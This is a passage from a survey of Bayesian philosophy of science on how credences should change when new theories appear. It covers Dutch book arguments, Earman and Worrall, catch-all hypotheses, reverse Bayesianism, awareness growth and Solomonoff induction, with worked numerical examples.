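Earman's verdict seems to conflict with a well-known argument for conditionalization. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The diachronic Dutch book argument, which David Lewis devised and Paul Teller published in 1973, uses bets made at different times. It is meant to show that anyone who plans to change her credences other than by conditionalization exposes herself to a sure loss.

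Before her experiment, the scientist had a credence of 0.5 in each of T1 and T2, 0.4 in E, and 0.625 in T1 given E. Suppose she plans to lower her credence in T1 to 0.5 if she sees E, and a bookmaker knows this. He sells her two tickets at prices she considers fair. The first costs 0.625 and pays 1 if T1 is true, but is refunded if E does not occur. The second costs 0.05 and pays 0.125 if E occurs.

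If E does not occur, she gets her 0.625 back and loses the 0.05. If E does occur, she makes 0.075 on the second ticket. But she now values the first ticket at only 0.5, so the bookmaker buys it back at that price and she loses 0.125 on it. Either way, she loses 0.05 overall.

She can also lose money when a new theory arrives. After the experiment she would pay 0.625 for a ticket on T1 and 0.375 for one on T2, or 1 in all. When T3 arrives and she renormalizes, she will sell them for 0.5 and 0.3, losing 0.2 whichever theory is true. She would have lost nothing here by shaving, because shaving doesn't change the prices of the old tickets.

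One reply is that such a loss shows only that the person has changed her mind. Someone who buys shares on Monday and sells them for less on Tuesday has certainly lost money, but she need not have been irrational on either day. The scientist who paid 1.20 for three tickets, of which at most one could win, differs because she accepted all the losing bets at once.

The reply is most convincing when the new theory comes as a surprise. The scientist who planned to put T1 at 0.5 could have foreseen the loss by comparing her plan with her current credences, so her fault, if it is one, was there from the start. But nobody can plan how to respond to T3 before thinking of it, and the bookmaker can't count on a profit unless he knows that a new theory is coming.

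But if she fully expects new theories and plans to renormalize for each, she knows that she will probably sell her two tickets for less than she paid, yet she still prices them as if T1 and T2 were the only possibilities. Strevens makes a similar objection to taxing the old theories. Someone whose credences in the known theories add up to 1 is committed to betting, at terrible odds, that no plausible new theory will turn up, and hardly any scientist would take that bet. He suggests that the credences may represent only part of what a scientist thinks and leave out her opinions about unknown theories. On that reading, they no longer settle which bets she should accept, so a Dutch book argument is much weaker.

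### Worrall's objections

A scientist who changes her mind is not thereby inconsistent, but people also change their minds for bad reasons. Worrall imagines a creationist who starts with a very high prior for her view, then gradually lowers its probability as evidence comes in. She then sincerely comes to feel that her whole background understanding has changed, so she calls for "a new round of bets" and gives creationism a very high prior again. Worrall thinks this is the opposite of scientific reasoning, and that a Bayesian who leaves priors and background beliefs to the individual has no grounds for calling it irrational.

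His example is a warning about re-started priors in particular. Making the creationist go through all the old evidence again after re-starting would stop her from leaving the fossils out, but she could still choose priors that cancel the evidence. If it favours evolution by a million to one, she can make her new prior odds a million times more favourable to creationism. Earman would presumably say that she has no good plausibility argument for doing so, but Worrall complains that Earman does not explain what makes such an argument good. If plausibility varies from person to person, talk of reasons and art forms hides a good deal of relativism, and if it does not, philosophers should be looking for the objective principles behind it. Worrall does concede that a neat set of formal rules is unlikely to capture all of theory change.

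Worrall also questions whether the shifts are as common as Earman thinks. Aristarchus had put the sun at the centre long before Copernicus. The wave theory of light was about a century and a half old when Augustin Fresnel made it successful in the early nineteenth century. Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, which suggests that the idea was already circulating. Worrall thinks that even relativity and quantum theory may have followed from new experimental results together with principles that physicists already accepted.

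These cases are mainly evidence against radical revolutions, in which the new theory was previously inconceivable. They are weaker evidence that scientists had credences in the new theories beforehand. Physicists could have written down many of the alternatives to general relativity earlier than they did, but nobody had a view about how probable these alternatives were until someone wrote them down.

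Worrall replies that Bayesians already assume a reasoner is logically omniscient, even about a tautology so complicated that she might never recognize it. He sees nothing wrong with similarly assuming that she had some initial credence in the new theory, however things seemed to her. Earman admits that his two kinds of revolution shade into each other, and that historians can afterwards describe even the most radical ones within a single framework. So Worrall suggests treating every revolution as conditionalization over a fixed set of possibilities.

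The two idealizations are not equally helpful, though, because logic fixes the credence of a tautology at 1 but does not fix the credence T3 should have had before the experiment. If the scientist supposes that T3 had a credence all along, she must still decide whether it was 0.1, 1/3 or 1/2. She will end up with 0.2, 0.53 or 0.71, depending on her answer and on the credences she thinks T1 and T2 should have had.

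## Later answers to Earman

Worrall's suggestion that T3 had a credence all along resembles Maher's earlier reply to Earman. In *Probabilities for new theories* (1995), Maher concludes that Bayesian theory deals successfully with theories nobody has entertained before. He thinks it can guide scientists' choice of method for giving new theories probabilities, and that it allows the probabilities of existing theories to change as a result.

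Steele and Stefánsson say in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that Maher assumes a scientist already has propositions standing for the theories people will formulate later, and gives each a credence above zero. She can't name T3 before anyone has thought of it, but she can have a credence that the next theory will be true. When T3 arrives, she learns something about the next theory and can conditionalize on what she has learned, a step Earman had called nonsensical.

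Suppose that before the experiment she gives T1 and T2 a credence of 0.4 each and the next theory 0.2. She thinks that, whichever theory is true, the next one is equally likely to give E a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, and that nobody will design it to fit the result. After observing E, she has credences of about 0.48 in T1, 0.29 in T2 and 0.24 in the next theory. She then learns that the next theory gives E a probability of 0.9. Conditionalizing on this changes her credences to 0.40, 0.24 and 0.36. This last step raises her credence in the new theory because it gave E a high probability, and lowers her credences in the old ones, using no rule except conditionalization.

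This works because she could describe in advance what she was going to learn. She can do that for a theory's likelihoods, and perhaps for how many adjustable numbers it contains. But an astronomer in 1800 would also have needed a credence in the next theory given that it replaced gravitational force with curved spacetime, a concept she didn't have. Steele and Stefánsson object that proposals like Maher's limit what a person can later become aware of. Maher's reply seems to handle Earman's milder case, the overlooked exponent, much better than the radical one.

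### A catch-all without a number

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that Bayesians need a rule besides conditionalization. Their "open-minded" Bayesian keeps a catch-all but, as Shimony advised, never settles how probable it is. They offer two ways of doing this.

In the "vocal" version, the scientist uses letters for the numbers she doesn't know: τ (the Greek letter tau) for the catch-all's prior, and x for the probability of E given the catch-all. If T1 and T2 have equal priors, each gets (1 − τ)/2, and

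P(T1 | E) = 0.25(1 − τ) / [0.40(1 − τ) + τx]

She can't turn this into a number. But the unknown parts cancel when she compares T1 with T2, as they did for Salmon, so T1 is still five-thirds as probable as T2. In the "silent" version, she drops the letters and gives all her credences on the assumption that the true theory is on her list. Her credences are then 0.625 in T1 and 0.375 in T2, the same as if she had no catch-all.

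When T3 is introduced, she takes its prior out of τ and leaves the priors of T1 and T2 alone. This is shaving, but it looks like renormalizing if the catch-all is left out of the comparison. The table assumes, for illustration, that the catch-all has a credence of 0.92 after the experiment.

| Credences | T1 | T2 | T3 | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the catch-all, before T3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | none | 0.92 |
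| With the catch-all, after T3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| Without the catch-all, before T3 | 0.625 | 0.375 | none | left out |
| Without the catch-all, after T3 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.53 | left out |

T1 and T2 keep their credences of 0.05 and 0.03, but their credences conditional on the truth being on the list both shrink by the same factor of about 0.47. The last row also matches what the scientist got by restarting from equal priors, because 0.09 is the credence T3 would have if it had started with the same prior as T1.

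Earman complained that shaving leaves later theories with smaller and smaller probabilities. In the table, the reserve can give nine more theories 0.09 each. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest thinking of the catch-all's prior as extremely close to 1. Because they never give it an exact value, there is no particular theory at which the reserve runs out. They concede that Earman's worry returns once τ is given a numerical value.

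The food inspector example shows how their rule applies to old evidence. Her five positive strips had a probability of only 0.00032 if the kitchen was careless, but they were certain if the strips were contaminated. If she now gives contamination the same prior as each of her two old hypotheses, it becomes 1 / 0.00032 = 3,125 times as probable as carelessness. Assuming one of the three hypotheses is true, her credence in a careless kitchen drops from 0.9999997 to about 0.0003, but carelessness is still 3.2 million times as probable as care.

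Equal priors probably give too much weight to contamination. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest setting a prior after the fact by using base rates, such as how often strips are contaminated. If the prior for contamination were only a thousandth of the prior for carelessness, the posterior odds would still favor contamination by about 3 to 1.

The vocal version is cumbersome because it carries letters for unknowns. In the silent version the scientist may simply choose a present credence for T3, in which case it isn't clear that E had any influence on it. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend a mixture, in which the scientist reasons silently until a new theory appears, switches to the vocal version to give it a prior and work out the effect of the old evidence, and then returns to the silent version. In effect she restarts her priors but has to keep the old theories in their old ratio, and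 she still risks counting E twice.

Earman's other objection was that shaving misdescribes scientific revolutions. Wenmackers and Romeijn define a hypothesis as an assignment of probabilities to possible observations, or a set of such assignments, and their catch-all contains every assignment that no known theory produces. The catch-all therefore contained the predictions of general relativity in 1800, even though nobody had the concepts to state the theory. This definition treats theories that make the same predictions as the same hypothesis, and Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge that, strictly speaking, their subject is new hypotheses, not new theories. They also do not cover revolutions that change what scientists regard as a possible observation.

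The main drawback is that the open-minded Bayesian has only conditional beliefs. The inspector's 0.0003 is her credence that the kitchen is careless, given that one of her three hypotheses is true. To decide whether to close the restaurant, she would presumably want the unconditional probability of carelessness, which she doesn't have. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this drawback to leave room for new theories.

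### When the old ratios should change

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø had proposed a similar rule, reverse Bayesianism, in 2013. It preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities when new ones appear, just as conditionalization preserves the ratios between the surviving possibilities when others are eliminated.

Steele and Stefánsson restrict the rule to pairs of incompatible propositions that are basic, meaning that they contain no "not", "and" or "or". Without this restriction, the scientist would have to keep T1 and "not T1" in the ratio 0.625 to 0.375, so T1 could never lose credence to T3.

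They then describe cases in which a reasonable person changes the ratios. Your partner says she has to work late, but that evening you see her go into your best friend's house, and you become convinced they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You had never thought of that, and it makes an affair less probable relative to their just being warm friends.

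In another case, the film at the local cinema might be a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to you that its language might be easy or difficult. You think the owner is simple-minded and would prefer easy films, and you associate easy language with thrillers. A thriller now seems more probable relative to a comedy than before.

An older example gives numbers for such a change. In *Theory change and Bayesian statistical inference* (Romeijn 2005), a vet tests a herd that the farmer claims to have treated with a drug. The infection rate is 40% among untreated cows and 20% among treated ones. Five cows in a row test positive, and her credence that the farmer treated the herd falls from 0.5 to 0.03. She then learns that the drug is an unstable vaccine, and that 2.5% of cows test positive after careful use and 90% after careless use. She assumes that a fifth of farmers are careless, which keeps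 the average for treated cows at 20%.

Romeijn has her divide the 0.03 in the same proportion, so that careless treatment gets 0.006. Ten more positive tests then raise it to 0.95. But the first five results were already strong evidence of careless treatment. If she starts again from 0.5 for no treatment, 0.4 for careful treatment and 0.1 for careless treatment, and conditionalizes on those five results, careless treatment gets about 0.92. The same evidence that made no treatment 32 times as probable as treatment before she knew about the vaccine now makes treatment more than 11 times as probable as no treatment. If she keeps the old ratio, she ignores what the first five tests show about a possibility she hadn't considered.

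The vet's case doesn't directly refute Wenmackers and Romeijn, because in their model the new hypothesis excludes all the old ones and leaves their likelihoods unchanged. The vet has instead divided an old hypothesis and found that it makes the evidence far more probable than she had thought. Steele and Stefánsson allow that preserving the ratios may be defensible in the model's limited setting. But even there, a new theory may change how plausible an old one looks, as T3 did when it made T2's unfamiliar force more credible.

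A defender of reverse Bayesianism could split each case into two steps. First you become aware that a surprise party is possible and keep the old ratios, and then you learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the second step would be odd, because nothing would prompt the learning. In the vet's case the prompt is clear, since she has a reason to look at the old results again. But she already knew those results, so conditionalization can't represent what she does.

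Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a further problem for the general rule, Reverse Bayesianism, and argues that no plausible restriction will repair it. She thinks the right answer depends on the attitudes people are already disposed to have towards propositions they aren't aware of. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, draws a different lesson from her cases. He separates a change in the set of propositions a person is aware of from the later step of extending that person's beliefs to the new ones. Reverse Bayesianism concerns only the later step, so he thinks philosophers need an account of the earlier one before they can state the rule properly.

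### Dividing old possibilities, and where theories come from

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that becoming aware of something can replace the whole set of possibilities a person considers, so there may be no credences that person has to hold fixed. Aronowitz finds that their account fits her pear example well, but complains that it leaves so much open that it is hard to test.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues the opposite, that awareness grows only by dividing possibilities a person already has. Suppose someone gives you a wrapped book, and you wonder whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. You have never heard of short stories. When you do hear of them, you seem to add a new possibility to your list. De Canson replies that you already had the possibility "something else" and have now divided it into short stories and the rest.

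On her account, a Bayesian includes "something else" because standard Bayesianism requires a person's possibilities to cover everything that could be true, not as a precaution against future discoveries. "A novel or poems" doesn't cover everything. Anyone with a credence in it must also have a credence in its negation, which is the catch-all and is formally no different from "it won't rain".

De Canson also denies that it is especially hard to assign a probability to the catch-all. If you know that your friend loves experimental literature, you may be fairly confident that the book is neither a novel nor poems. A physicist who has studied the many past theories that failed may be confident that the right theory is one nobody has formulated. Many ordinary hypotheses are also hard to assess. Someone with no training in physics who hears of two rival theories may have no more idea how probable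 they are than how probable "something else" is.

These examples show that a person can have good reasons for a definite credence in the catch-all. A physicist impressed by past failures might even choose something like the 0.92 in the table, which would postpone Earman's dwindling problem for a long time. The examples help less with Salmon's difficulty, because a record of failed theories gives her little idea how probable an unknown theory would make a particular result. Dividing the catch-all also doesn't settle how much of it T3 should get.

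Aronowitz suspects that the answer depends partly on how someone found T3. On one account she cites, Kepler built a physical theory in stages by analogy. Other theories come from a whim, from another person or from chance. Suppose one physicist derives T3 from a close analogy with a well-tested theory, and another gets the same equations by trying formulas at random until one fits E. It seems reasonable for a colleague to give T3 more credence in the first case, even though its content and its likelihood of 0.9 are the same in both. Shimony's test for a serious proposal rested on a similar idea.

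Bayesians don't generally treat the invention of theories as something that can be more or less rational. Aronowitz therefore thinks they may be unable to solve the problem with their own resources. A Bayesian could reply that how a new theory was found is just more evidence about it. But before first assigning the theory a credence, she would need credences about how often each way of finding theories leads to true ones.

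### Every computable theory from the start

Some philosophers would replace conditionalization. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* examines rules that use "ur-priors", roughly the credences a person should have before any evidence, and lists new theories among the problems that have led people to such rules. The most ambitious choice of starting credences gives some probability to every theory whose predictions a computer could calculate.

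Ray Solomonoff proposed universal induction in 1964, and Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) defend it in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. Each hypothesis is in effect a computer program that assigns probabilities to observations. Its prior halves with each additional binary digit in the shortest program that computes those probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as combining Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with Ockham's preference for the simplest one.

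Suppose the shortest programs for T1 and T2 are equally long, and the one for T3 is two digits longer. The priors are then in the ratio 4 to 4 to 1. Multiplying by the likelihoods of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9 gives 2, 1.2 and 0.9, so among these three theories T1 has a credence of about 0.49, T2 0.29 and T3 0.22. T3 had its prior before anyone thought of it, and E counted in its favour as soon as it was observed, so the order in which people invent theories makes no difference. Infinitely many theories can have positive priors, because the priors of longer programs shrink fast enough to keep the total from exceeding 1.

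Neither of Earman's objections to shaving applies to such a reasoner if a computer could calculate the new theory's predictions. She is Glymour's ideal Bayesian, who never meets a novel theory, but with her priors specified. No real scientist can be like her. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every hypothesis, so even a computer with unlimited time could not calculate all the priors exactly. The priors also depend on the programming language. If a change of language makes T3's program ten digits shorter relative to T1's, T3's prior grows about a thousandfold relative to T1's, and one experiment is far too little evidence to offset that. Rathmanner and Hutter treat this way of setting priors as a gold standard for practical methods to approximate.

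A limited reasoner will have examined only a few of the possible programs, and T3 may not be among them. When someone shows it to her, she can estimate its length, assign it a prior based on that length and conditionalize on E again. This at least gives her a principled way to restart her priors, whereas most of the other replies leave T3's share of the probability to her judgment. She still can't tell how much credence belongs to the programs she hasn't examined, or be sure that she has found the shortest program for T3. If a colleague finds one that is two digits shorter, T3's prior becomes equal to T1's and its credence rises from 0.22 to 0.53 without any new observation.
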